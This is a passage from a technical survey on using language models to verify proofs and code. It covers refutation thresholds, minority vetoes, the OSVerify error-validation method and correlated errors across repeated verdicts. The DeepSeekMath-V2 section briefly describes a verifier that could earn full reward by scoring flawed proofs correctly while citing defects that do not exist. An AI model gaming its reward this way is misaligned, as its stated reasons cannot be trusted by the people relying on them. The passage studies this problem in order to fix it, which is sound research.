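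All this depends on keeping the rejected proofs. Moshkov and colleagues tried, but did not adopt, a filter meant to save compute, which gave each first-round proof three quick verdicts and passed only the best 32 on for revision. They tested it on problems that had taken the standard system at least one round of revision, and traced each accepted proof back to its first-round attempt. The filter would have discarded that attempt in 44% of cases. Human experts graded the accepted proofs that would have been lost and found 13 of 14 fully correct.

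### When valid candidates are rare and precious

In open research, a false reject can be worse than a false accept. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system and then human experts screened answers to 700 conjectures listed as open. The project resolved 13 of them, fewer than 2%, and eight of those already had solutions in the literature. Discarding even one of the other five would have been a serious loss. But expert time is limited too. *Bolzano* (2026) describes an automated system for mathematical research that made 3,800 attempts on open problems. Its developers sent a few hundred solutions to the researchers whose papers had posed the problems.

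For this situation, Nie and colleagues cap the false-reject rate and maximize the catch rate within that limit, an objective they call one-sided verification. The share of valid candidates doesn't affect the choice of threshold, but it affects how much the experts still have to read.

The number of candidates an expert reads for each valid one found is the reciprocal of the valid share of accepted candidates. If p is again the share of all candidates that are valid, this works out as

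reviews per valid solution found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − catch rate) / [p(1 − false-reject rate)].

The 1 is the valid solution, and the fraction is the number of invalid candidates an expert reads along with it. Suppose 2% of candidates are valid and the rule rejects 5% of the valid ones. Without a filter, an expert reads 50 candidates per valid solution. The rule reduces that number to about 32 with a catch rate of 40%, about 11 with 80%, and about 6 with 90%.

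The formula should not be minimized alone, because it leaves out the valid solutions that the rule rejects. The next table covers the example verifier giving nine verdicts on each of 5,000 candidates, 100 of which are valid.

| Rule | Valid solutions found | Candidates read | Reviews per valid solution found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First refutation (r = 1) | 39 | 236 | 6.1 |
| Two of nine | 77 | 1,038 | 13.4 |
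| Three of nine | 95 | 2,363 | 25 |
| No filter | 100 | 5,000 | 50 |

Rejecting at the first refutation takes the least reading per solution found but finds only 39 of the 100 solutions. Raising the threshold to r = 2 takes about 800 more readings and finds 39 more solutions, or about 21 readings for each. Raising it again to r = 3 takes 77 readings for each further solution. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the field. Few experts would read 77 failed proofs to recover a routine lemma, but many would for a famous conjecture.

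Nie and colleagues compared fixed rules with the best possible threshold on three sets of solutions, using 16 verdicts per solution and a 5% limit on false rejects. The sets were *Hard2Verify*, 108 Putnam solutions, and FirstProof-Eval, which contains 94 solutions to 20 research-level problems. The table gives the catch rates for gpt-5-mini.

| Benchmark | First refutation (r = 1) | Best threshold within the limit | All 16 refute (r = 16) |
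|---|---|---|---|
| *Hard2Verify* | 82.9% | 82.9% | 50.9% |
| Putnam | over the limit | 58.1% | 34.6% |
| FirstProof-Eval | over the limit | 42.6% | 32.3% |

On *Hard2Verify*, the first-refutation rule (r = 1) worked best and rejected none of the 37 valid solutions. On the other two benchmarks, the same model and rule rejected more than 10% of valid solutions. A developer who had tested only on *Hard2Verify* would have concluded that r = 1 never rejects valid solutions, and would then have lost valid proofs on research problems. The middle column is somewhat optimistic because the team chose those thresholds using the same solutions it scored.

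### Why more verdicts stop helping

If verdicts were independent and every valid candidate were equally easy to recognize, enough verdicts would separate valid from invalid candidates almost perfectly. Nie and colleagues increased the number of verdicts from 1 to 64 and found that the catch rate levelled off, in most cases within the first few dozen. With gpt-oss-120b and a 5% limit on false rejects, the best threshold caught 41.4% of invalid Putnam solutions with 16 verdicts and 39.7% with 64. On FirstProof-Eval, it caught 35.6% with either number of verdicts.

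More verdicts give a better estimate of how often the verifier would refute a particular solution, but they don't change that frequency. Suppose a verifier refutes most valid solutions in 10% of runs, but misunderstands one valid solution in ten and refutes it in 90% of runs. It also refutes 40% of invalid solutions in nearly every run and the rest in half of runs. To keep false rejects below 5%, the developer must accept most of the misunderstood solutions, so the cutoff for rejection must be above 90% refutations. Even with unlimited verdicts, that cutoff catches only the 40% of invalid solutions that the verifier refutes in nearly every run.

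If the developer could accept a false-reject rate slightly above 10%, the cutoff could drop to 30% of verdicts and the same verifier would catch every invalid solution. Looking at the whole curve before fixing a limit can show where a slightly higher false-reject rate would catch many more invalid solutions. The two valid Putnam solutions that all 16 runs refuted suggest that real verifiers do misunderstand some solutions this persistently. If the limit can't move, the remaining options are a better verifier or a different kind of check.

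### A minority veto for agreeable judges

A minority veto rejects an output when a few judges refute it, even if many more pass it. It is stricter than a majority vote but more lenient than rejecting at the first refutation. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested it on feedback about 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Language models wrote comments on the mistakes, and 14 models judged each comment valid or invalid. Human experts had labelled the comments from six of the models that wrote feedback.

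Most of the judges accepted too many comments, typically passing more than 96% of valid ones but catching less than 25% of invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also rejected the most valid ones, about 16%. Overall accuracy didn't reveal the problem because only about 7.5% of comments were invalid, so a judge that passed everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

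With judges like these, a majority rarely rejects an invalid comment. Jain and colleagues tried every threshold and found that rejecting at four refutations out of 14 worked best. This rule caught 30.9% of invalid comments, up from 19.2% under majority voting, and still passed 95.5% of valid ones. Rejecting at the first refutation (r = 1) would have caught about three quarters of invalid comments, but it could have rejected up to 42% of valid ones, since all 14 judges agreed on only 58% of those.

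However, the team mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, so it chose the threshold that made these estimates most accurate. The largest error for any of the six models was 2.8 percentage points with the veto and 4.8 with a majority. An estimate can be accurate even when the decisions on individual comments are not, because the two kinds of mistake can cancel out. In a batch of 1,000 comments with 75 invalid ones, the veto would catch 23 of the invalid comments and wrongly reject 42 valid ones. It would pass 935 comments, close to the 925 that are valid. But nearly two thirds of its rejections would be mistakes, so it would be of little use to a school that wanted to filter out bad feedback.

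Correcting for each judge's known error rates gave better estimates of the share of valid comments than any vote did. If a judge passes 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, and passes 94.5% of a new model's comments, then about 93% of the new model's comments must be valid, because 0.93 × 96% + 0.07 × 75% is about 94.5%. Jain and colleagues fitted these error rates for all 14 judges together. When they had human labels for five of the six models, the largest error on the remaining model averaged 1.2 percentage points.

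The veto did have an advantage when verdicts were unusable. Nearly 10% were unusable at first, often because a judge had misquoted the comment or used the wrong format. A majority rule that required eight passes treated these verdicts as votes against the comment, and its largest error was 14.8 points until the team repaired most of them. Counting refutations instead of passes avoided this problem, and the veto's results hardly changed after the repairs.

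The threshold of four suits these judges, mostly models from 2024 and 2025 such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team chose it using the same human labels it used to measure the error, so 2.8 points is probably too favorable. Unlike these lenient judges, most of the seven code judges in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) are strict. When the vote was close, that panel rejected 33.7% of correct programs, compared with 7.5% otherwise. A minority veto would make such a panel reject even more correct code.

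Close votes can also go to a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses labelled examples to set a limit on how uncertain a judge may be. Above that limit, the judge searches the web for evidence, and if it is still uncertain, it leaves the case to a human. In the Nemotron audit, proofs with one to four refutations would have been good candidates for this approach, since 62 were valid and 43 were not.

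## Checking a refutation before it counts

A threshold rule counts refutations regardless of which errors they report. If two of nine runs reject a proof, the count is two whether both found the same gap or each reported a different error that doesn't exist. A verifier can instead collect further verdicts on each reported error. It still rejects the proof for a single error, but only if those verdicts confirm it, so one run's false report is no longer enough.

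Nie and colleagues built OSVerify on this idea. They reasoned that finding an error requires searching the whole solution, while checking a reported error is a narrower task that the same model should do more reliably.

### How OSVerify reaches a decision

1. **Split the solution.** A model divides the text into two parts at a suitable boundary, then divides each part again unless it is already too simple to split. With the usual two levels, this gives up to seven pieces: the whole solution, two parts and four smaller parts.
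2. **Propose errors.** For each piece, a model called the proposer lists possible errors and explains how each would invalidate the solution. It sees the complete problem and solution but concentrates on the piece. The system merges identical reports.
3. **Validate each error.** A second prompt, the validator, judges one proposed error at a time, usually in 16 separate runs. Each run labels the error as not real, minor or substantial.
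4. **Score the solution.** An error's score is the share of runs that label it substantial. The solution's score is the highest score of any of its errors, or zero if the proposer found none.
5. **Compare with a threshold.** The system rejects the solution if its score reaches the threshold.

The progressive form of the first-refutation rule also checks a proof in smaller and smaller pieces, but it rejects the proof on any report. In OSVerify a report only starts an investigation, so the proposer can report a step without being sure it is wrong. It is instructed to lean towards reporting a doubtful step if the rest of the proof depends on it.

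An olympiad proof might go from f(x)² = x² to "f(x) is x everywhere or −x everywhere" without ruling out mixtures of the two. If the proposer reports three errors, we can compare the votes with those for a version of the proof that includes the missing lines.

| Proposed error | "Substantial" votes out of 16, lines missing | "Substantial" votes out of 16, lines present |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing shows that the sign is the same for every x | 13 | 2 |
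| The check of f(x) = −x contains a sign slip | 3 | 3 |
| The proof divides by x without excluding x = 0 (in fact it never divides by x) | 1 | 1 |
| Highest score | 13/16, or 0.81 | 3/16, or 0.19 |
| Decision at a threshold of 0.75 | reject | accept |

The first-refutation rule would reject both versions, because each has at least one reported error. Averaging over the three errors would give the flawed proof a score of only 0.35, since the two weak objections would dilute the strong one. OSVerify pools the verdicts on each error but takes the maximum across errors.

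Pooling removes the validator's occasional mistakes very effectively. If the validator wrongly confirms an imaginary error in 20% of runs, the chance of 12 or more confirmations in 16 independent runs is about 3 in a million. But extra runs measure how convincing an error is, which is not quite the same as whether it is real, so an imaginary error that convinces the validator in 90% of runs still gets 12 or more confirmations 98% of the time.

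Because the rule takes the maximum, each imaginary error proposed for a valid solution raises the chance of a false rejection. If there are three, each must have less than about a 1.7% chance of surviving validation to keep the false-reject rate below 5%. The validator can only confirm errors the proposer has found. If the proposer lists a real fatal error for 85% of invalid solutions and the validator confirms 95% of those errors, the system catches about 81% of invalid solutions.

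The grading standard determines which errors count as substantial, and Nie and colleagues wrote one into the instructions for each benchmark. Under their Putnam standard, a gap is minor if a competent reader can readily fill it without changing the method. The missing lines in the olympiad proof are short, so under that standard the first error might receive too few "substantial" votes for the proof to be rejected.

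### Results against voting

The main comparison held the false-reject rate to 5% and measured the catch rate. Voting used 16 verdicts on the whole solution with the best threshold r, and OSVerify used 16 verdicts on each proposed error.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b: voting | gpt-oss-120b: OSVerify | gpt-5-mini: voting | gpt-5-mini: OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 58.1% | 82.9% |
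| *Hard2Verify* | 69.2% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

*Catch rates with at most 5% of valid solutions rejected.*

OSVerify did better in every row, but it added least on *Hard2Verify*, where gpt-5-mini could already reject at the first refutation without losing any valid solution. Checking refutations helps most when many of them are wrong.

Suppose that 2% of candidates are valid and each rule rejects 5% of those. With gpt-oss-120b's catch rates on FirstProof-Eval, an expert would read about 34 candidates per valid one under voting and 23 under OSVerify. That is about a third fewer candidates to read, though most of them would still be wrong.

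Nie and colleagues again chose the thresholds using the same solutions they scored, so the absolute figures are biased upward for both methods. The Putnam100 result for gpt-oss-120b also varied a lot depending on which stored verdicts they drew, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

The earlier Putnam test, which set thresholds on separate solutions, is more convincing. At the 5% target, voting had no usable threshold, but OSVerify did if all 16 validator runs had to confirm the same error. With that threshold, OSVerify caught 45 of 58 invalid solutions to new problems and rejected 2 of 50 valid ones. At the 10% target, it caught 47 invalid solutions and rejected 3 valid ones, while voting caught 17 and rejected 1.

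OSVerify uses more model calls than 16 votes do, so part of its advantage could have come from extra computation. But when both methods used about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, under the same 5% limit, voting caught 41.4% of invalid solutions and OSVerify caught 86.2%. Voting's detection rate had levelled off by then. The 86.2% is higher than the figure in the table because it comes from the best combination of splitting depth and validator runs within the budget, again chosen using the test solutions.

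The team also tested its starting assumption that reported errors are easier to judge than whole solutions. On FirstProof-Eval, gpt-oss-120b's votes on whole solutions ranked a random invalid solution above a random valid one 68% of the time. Its votes on individual errors ranked a substantial error above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time. The comparison supports the assumption, but GPT-6 Astra labeled the individual errors, so the 90% partly measures agreement with a stronger model.

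### Training a model to judge refutations

The validator can be trained because its task is clear and has a yes-or-no answer. Nie and colleagues collected 1,687 proposed errors. They labelled every error proposed against a valid solution as insufficient for rejection. For invalid solutions, they gave an untrained validator the reference answer and kept an error as substantial only if at least three of five runs agreed. They then trained gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label. The trained validator works without the reference answer.

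At the 5% limit, training raised the catch rate from 70.4% to 89.6% on Putnam100 and from 58.0% to 62.3% on FirstProof-Eval. On *Hard2Verify* it fell slightly, from 84.7% to 83.2%, because the untrained validator already confirmed nearly everything useful that the proposer found. Training made the largest difference when the rule was not allowed to reject any valid Putnam solutions. The catch rate then rose from zero to 85.8%, because without training even a threshold of 16 out of 16 rejected a valid solution.

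The Putnam results may overstate the benefit of training. Most of the examples from valid solutions came from the Putnam competition, so the validator could have learned to discount objections to the style of the official solutions. FirstProof-Eval was not used in training, so its gain of about four points is a more reliable estimate.

DeepSeekMath-V2 had used a trained judge of refutations a year earlier, for a different purpose. Training initially rewarded its verifier for predicting the experts' score. Shao and colleagues point out that such a verifier can get full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. A critique like that is useless to a model that has to repair the proof.

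They therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, which reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's critique, and judges whether the reported defects exist and justify the score. Mathematical experts first rated a set of critiques to provide training data. The rubric gives a critique 0 if all the reported defects are wrong and 0.5 if only some are. If all the defects are real, it gives 1 unless the critique has errors of expression or its score does not match the defects.

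The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score supported by imaginary defects earned no reward. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The verifier therefore gave better reasons for its scores but did not recognize more flawed proofs. However, the meta-verifier produced these ratings, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so independent experts might have seen a smaller gain.

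The meta-verifier is designed not to look for errors that the verifier missed. If a critique reports no defects, the rubric requires the meta-verifier to treat the critique's error analysis as reasonable, even if the proof contains an obvious mistake. Like OSVerify's validator, the meta-verifier can cancel a refutation but can't create one.

Shao and colleagues also used meta-checks to label new proofs for training. The procedure samples n critiques of a proof and runs m meta-checks on each critique that reports a problem. A critique counts as valid if a majority of its meta-checks confirm it. If at least k valid critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, that score becomes the proof's label. If the meta-checks confirm none of the reported problems, the label is 1. In every other case, the procedure discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

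Suppose eight critiques give a proof two scores of 0, one of 0.5 and five of 1, and that k = 2. If the meta-checks confirm both critiques that gave a 0, the label is 0, even though most of the critiques passed the proof. If they confirm none of the three objections, the label is 1. If they confirm only one of the critiques that gave a 0, the proof gets no automatic label. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in the team's quality checks.

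Doubtful cases can be left out of a training set, but a system that has to decide on a particular proof would need a rule or a person to settle them.

### Real errors in papers whose conclusions stand

A confirmed error does not settle whether to reject a long paper. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger commercial models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each presented as the solution to a central problem in its field. OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions remained valid after revision.

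Rejecting a paper for one real error would therefore have rejected all 11. That rule is right for checking whether the text is correct as written, but OSVerify was designed for deciding whether an expert should spend time on a result. For that purpose, the rule is wrong because it would have discarded 11 major results over repairable mistakes.

A long paper is likely to contain at least one mistake. If each of its 50 lemmas has a 2% chance of containing a mistake that needs correction, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 64%. Whether a mistake matters depends on what else uses the faulty lemma and whether the lemma can be repaired.

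Errors in the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 led to both withdrawals and corrections. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the company withdrew three a day later because of a single sign error, which invalidated a central argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 others to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

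In a long paper, it is better to reject a faulty lemma than the whole document. A confirmed error suspends the lemma and the results that rely on it until someone repairs the argument, and the rest of the paper stands.

The study of the 11 preprints gives no count of reported errors that the experts dismissed, so it provides no false-alarm rate. A more ambitious trial, in which Nie and colleagues paired OSVerify with an automated problem solver, doesn't provide one either. The two systems produced proofs of three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a set of conjectures linking several areas of number theory. OSVerify passed the final proofs, and experts confirmed them. These three successes are encouraging, but they provide little evidence of how often OSVerify would pass an invalid proof of similar difficulty.

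### Making the structure of a proof explicit

To trace the effect of an error, a verifier needs a record of which parts of the proof depend on which. In the method from *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. A dependency graph, which must not contain cycles, records which modules use which conclusions.

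The verifier then checks one module at a time, assuming that the conclusions the module cites are correct. Another prompt, the *calibrator*, reads all the objections and decides which ones matter at a chosen level of strictness. A typo can therefore count against a paper about to go to print but not against a draft.

One of the paper's examples closely resembles the proof with the missing case. A solution to an olympiad problem had shown that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. The solution later used this result in a lemma as if it meant that all nonzero members of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The verifier detected the difference when the earlier conclusion was written out next to the lemma that cites it.

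On *Hard2Verify*, with GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, this method flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof than a direct check, and both found about 90% of the incorrect steps. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, both methods found only about 60% of the errors after eight runs.

The authors' revision notes in that collection show why the dependency graph matters. According to one note, correcting a lemma left the main results unchanged. According to another, a faulty lemma affects the main result, which may or may not be true.

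The rewriting adds a risk, since the model may repair a gap or introduce one while translating. The method can compare the two versions and patch any differences, but a model also makes this comparison and may get it wrong.

Block-by-block checking and separate validation also work together. When Nie and colleagues used the block verifier to propose errors and their own validator to check them, gpt-oss-120b caught 94.4% of invalid solutions on *Hard2Verify* at the 5% limit. Voting with the block verifier caught 89.6%, and OSVerify with its ordinary proposer caught 84.7%. When the rule could not reject any valid solution, the combination still caught 92.6%, while voting with the block verifier caught none.

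Modules help with what a proof contains, but a missing case has no line to check. *Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage* addresses this with OC-PVerify, a system that lists what the proof must establish: the conditions of the theorems it uses, the cases it must treat, the results it imports and the link to the final conclusion. For the olympiad proof, one item would be that the sign is the same for every nonzero x. A reader going line by line can overlook this, but someone with the list has to find where the proof shows it.

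OC-PVerify concentrates on the riskiest obligations on its list and rejects the proof at the first fatal failure, provided the refutation passes a check that it is faithful to the proof's text. For example, an objection fails this check if it attacks a claim that isn't in the proof. An optional final audit looks for fatal obligations missing from the list.

The results are mixed. On 300 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, the progressive form of the first-refutation rule remained the strongest method, with 90.0% accuracy. On the first 50 solutions, OC-PVerify with its check on refutations raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, or by four solutions. A separate audit reached 96% with no false accepts, but the verifier had the marking scheme, which doesn't exist for an open problem. So far, the evidence supports OC-PVerify more as a description of what a verifier should look for than as a better verifier.

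Some objections show only that a step lacks support, not that it is false, and a system can record the difference. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), the instructions let the verifier mark a step as flawed only if it can state an explicit flaw. A step that lacks confirmation stays open. An open step is a reason not to accept the proof yet, and the author knows which step needs more support.

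### Refutations that a computer can run

The verdicts of validators and meta-verifiers are still judgments. Some refutations can be checked more decisively because they include a specific input or object. A program that crashes on an empty list has a bug even if many reviewers approved it, and one number that violates an inequality refutes the claim that it always holds. If the test is correct, its false-alarm rate is zero and one failure is enough to reject the output, just as one witness in Rabin's primality test is enough to prove a number composite.

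Nie and colleagues re-examined the labels of *Hard2Verify* and found a good example in a problem about cutting a large rectangle into smaller ones so that no three share a corner. Human experts had marked as valid a solution that included the claim that every interior cut must run all the way across, leaving parallel strips.

A 2 × 2 square can be divided into one strip across the top half and two unit squares in the bottom half. The vertical cut stops at the center of the large square, which is a corner of both unit squares but not of the strip. No point is a corner of three rectangles, so the arrangement is allowed, but the pieces aren't parallel strips. Anyone can check this with a sketch, and a short script could check it by listing the corners. The team changed the solution's label to invalid.

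When a program fails a test, the fault may lie in the test. Suppose a program must return the lower of the two middle values when a list has an even number of entries. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it correctly returns 2, but the test expects the average, 2.5. Rerunning the test will produce the same failure, so a validator needs to check the expected answer against the task description.

Numerical checks can fail because of rounding, which exact arithmetic avoids. In standard double-precision arithmetic, the square of √2 comes out as 2.0000000000000004, so a script would report a violation of the true statement that (√2)² is at most 2.

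A correct counterexample can also be applied to the wrong claim. For the olympiad proof, a script might return f(x) = |x|. This exposes the gap in the argument but does not refute the conclusion, because |x| fails the original equation. When x = 1 and y = −1, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0. Nie and colleagues instruct their validator to confirm that a counterexample satisfies every assumption behind the challenged claim, and to distinguish a missing explanation from a false conclusion.

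Passing every test is weaker evidence that code is correct than failing one test is that it is wrong. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* examines bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, where the project's own tests could not distinguish the faulty code from the corrected version. A formal specification, which states precisely what the code must do, could distinguish them.

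But someone has to write the specification. In *VeriBench*, coding agents write programs together with theorems about them in Lean. A model judge estimated that the agents' theorems covered at most 11% of what the reference theorems required. Lean can check a proof of such a theorem, but the program may still be wrong in ways the theorem doesn't cover.

A proof in ordinary prose can also answer a slightly different question from the one posed. Before checking the steps in detail, the verifier in *QED* (2026), a system for generating proofs on open problems, therefore compares the original problem word by word with the claim the proof establishes. If the problem is ambiguous, no comparison can settle which reading is right. Under the verifier instructions in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in theoretical computer science, the model must leave an ambiguous statement open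 or flag it for human review.

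## Errors that repeated verdicts share

Checking reported errors more closely doesn't help with an error that no run reports. If verdicts were independent, a verifier that catches an error in 30% of runs would miss it nine times in a row only 4% of the time. In practice, a verifier that misses an error once is likely to miss it again, and other verifiers often miss it too.

### Why verdicts depend on each other

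Repeated verdicts share errors partly because some errors in a proof are easier to find than others. Almost any run will detect that a proof computes 7 × 8 as 54, but most runs can miss an omitted case. If the first run misses an error, the error is probably hard to find, so the second run will probably miss it too, even if each run reads the proof afresh.

A verifier can also have a blind spot, a kind of error it misses in every run. Suppose a model has learned from careless solutions that f(x)² = x² implies f(x) = x everywhere or f(x) = −x everywhere. It will pass the olympiad proof with the missing case every time. Another model trained on the same solutions may do the same, so changing the verifier doesn't always remove the blind spot.

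The example verifier used so far refutes 30% of invalid candidates and 10% of valid ones. Suppose a fifth of invalid candidates always pass, and the verifier refutes each of the others in 37.5% of runs. Its average detection rate is still 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. But nine runs now refute 0.8 × (1 − 0.625⁹) of invalid candidates, or 79%, and no number of runs can refute more than 80%.

False alarms can also fall on the same candidates every time. If the verifier always refutes the same tenth of valid candidates and never refutes the rest, its false-alarm rate is still 0.1. The first-refutation rule then rejects 10% of valid candidates, whether the verifier runs once or a hundred times.

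| Nine verdicts, first-refutation rule | Independent verdicts | Uneven verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 96% | 79% |
| False-reject rate | 61% | 10% |
| Valid candidates accepted, out of 100 | 39 | 90 |
| Invalid candidates accepted, out of 900 | 36 | 190 |
| Valid share of accepted | 52% | 32% |

Dependence therefore weakens both the main argument for the first-refutation rule and the main objection to it. A developer who ran the verifier only once per candidate couldn't tell which column applied, because d and f are the same in both.

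### Why later checks find less

Aksu's Odds Law assumes that checks err independently. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, lets the chance of missing an error vary from candidate to candidate. To get the chance that all n runs miss, Han raises each candidate's miss probability to the power n and then averages the results. This is never smaller than the result of the independent formula, which averages the miss probabilities first and then raises that average to the power n.

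This happens because each check mostly removes errors that are easy to detect. In the example, 20% of invalid candidates have undetectable errors at the start, but 94% of those that survive nine checks do. A tenth verdict would catch only 2% of the survivors, compared with 30% if verdicts were independent.

A complete blind spot also limits how much confidence an accepted candidate deserves. If a fifth of invalid candidates always pass, acceptance can multiply the odds that a candidate is valid by at most five, even if the verifier never rejects a valid one. If one candidate in ten is valid to begin with, at most 36% of accepted candidates will be valid.

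Assuming that verdicts are independent can be badly misleading even when the verifier has no complete blind spot. In one of Han's examples, half of the candidates are valid, and the verifier never refutes a valid one but misses 30% of errors on average. The correlation between two verdicts on the same invalid candidate is 0.3. After ten passing verdicts, the formula that assumes independence puts the chance that a candidate is invalid at about 6 in a million. The true figure is 1.8%, roughly 3,000 times higher. These results come from calculations and simulations, so they show how large the mistake can be but not how large it is for any particular verifier.

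### What happens as runs are added

Over many runs, whether a candidate is rejected depends on the share of runs in which the verifier refutes it. The table gives the chance of rejection for four candidates.

| Share of runs that refute | Majority of 9 | Majority of 99 | First refutation in 9 | First refutation in 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 17% | 86% |
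| 40% | 27% | 2% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A majority vote converges on the verifier's usual verdict. If the 40% candidate is invalid, more votes make a wrong result more likely. With enough runs, the first-refutation rule rejects every candidate that the verifier sometimes refutes, including a valid one that it refutes in only 2% of runs. Neither rule uses the extra runs to check whether the verifier is right.

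The first-refutation rule can do harm when many checks are run. Suppose a fifth of invalid candidates are undetectable, as before, but each check now wrongly rejects any given valid candidate 10% of the time. If one candidate in ten is valid, the valid share of accepted candidates rises to 19% after six checks, then falls to 6% after twenty, below the 10% from accepting everything. By then the checks have removed most valid candidates, while all the undetectable errors remain. Han proves more generally that later checks can do harm even when the first one helps, if candidates that almost always pass are rarer among the valid ones than among the invalid ones.

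### How much real verdicts repeat each other

Repeated verdicts from one model often add little information. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 prompts, repeating each comparison ten times. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of the prompts. Some of that agreement is unsurprising because the temperature was zero.

At a temperature of 0.7, Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, still found strong dependence. Seven open models judged ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On a test set with about equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation ρ between two verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent verdicts:

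effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten verdicts were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, no number of verdicts can be worth more than two independent ones. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random error, so it doesn't give the catch rate of the first-refutation rule. The models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and comparing an answer with a reference is a different task from finding a gap in a proof.

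The evidence for proofs is similar but more limited. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* tested verifiers on 21 research-level proofs. At a temperature of 1.0, the ordinary GPT-5.4 verifier repeatedly accepted certain invalid proofs and reported gaps in certain valid ones.

Using different models helps less than one would expect from their number. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. In a simulation,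 a majority vote of judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time.

Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and using a statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates. Even with access to the correct labels, these closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent voting. Weighting improved results in *Weaver*, but it can't recover a correct verdict that no verifier gives. In Kohli's study, "correct" meant the majority opinion of 100 human annotators, so when nine models disagree with that majority on an ambiguous sentence, they may be reading it reasonably.

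### A false proof with 24 perfect scores

The Nemotron audit contains a clear example of an error that a whole panel missed. The outside jury judged two accepted proofs invalid. One lost a single point for a small logical formality, and the other received 0 points.

That proof was supposed to establish the best possible value of some quantity. It relied on the false assumption that rearranging columns would change nothing essential, and Moshkov and colleagues report that an explicit counterexample refutes the claimed value. Each of the three Nemotron models had judged the proof eight times and given it a full score every time. Any threshold on those 24 judgments, including the first-refutation rule, would therefore have accepted it.

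The 24 scores are less surprising than they look because the proof was accepted only after the first 16 judgments had all given it full scores. Selecting proofs this way was bound to let through some undetected errors. The eight later judgments by the general-release model were a fresh test, but that model also accepted nearly a third of the audit's other invalid proofs. The case shows that repeated judgments can all miss the same error, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

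The two overrated proofs at the 2026 olympiad are weaker evidence that the models share a blind spot. The models overestimated the system's total by only about two points, so they must have given these two proofs about 4 points between them instead of the official 2. They therefore did not mistake either proof for a complete solution. Moshkov and colleagues may be right about the blind spot, but an error of about two points across two problems can't establish it.

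### Models that check their own family's work

A verifier's blind spot is most dangerous when the model that writes the candidate shares it, because the writer then produces the errors that the verifier misses. In *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning*, Alwani and Wang measured this on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. One model wrote both a solution and the executable checks for it. The false-accept rate was 13.8% overall and rose from 1.4% on the easiest problems to 30.8% on the hardest.

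Their alternative uses a model from another family, which is given the problem but not the solution and writes a short program to test the final answer. The strictest version requires several such programs to agree. On MATH-500, it accepted only 171 of 498 answers, although the solver often gets those problems right. All 171 were correct. On newer competition problems, it accepted just 3% to 12% of answers, and those were again correct.

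The new model may not account for all of the improvement, because hiding the solution also keeps the checker from being misled by a persuasive but wrong argument. The method requires a final answer to test, which most proofs lack.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and varied which model checked which. Verification improved results most when the solver and the verifier came from different families, and least when a model checked itself. Better solvers were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong solutions from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

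Models from different developers can still make the same errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average in one large collection of results. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. As verifiers improve, they may make fewer mistakes but have a larger fraction of them in common.

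### When a second verifier helps

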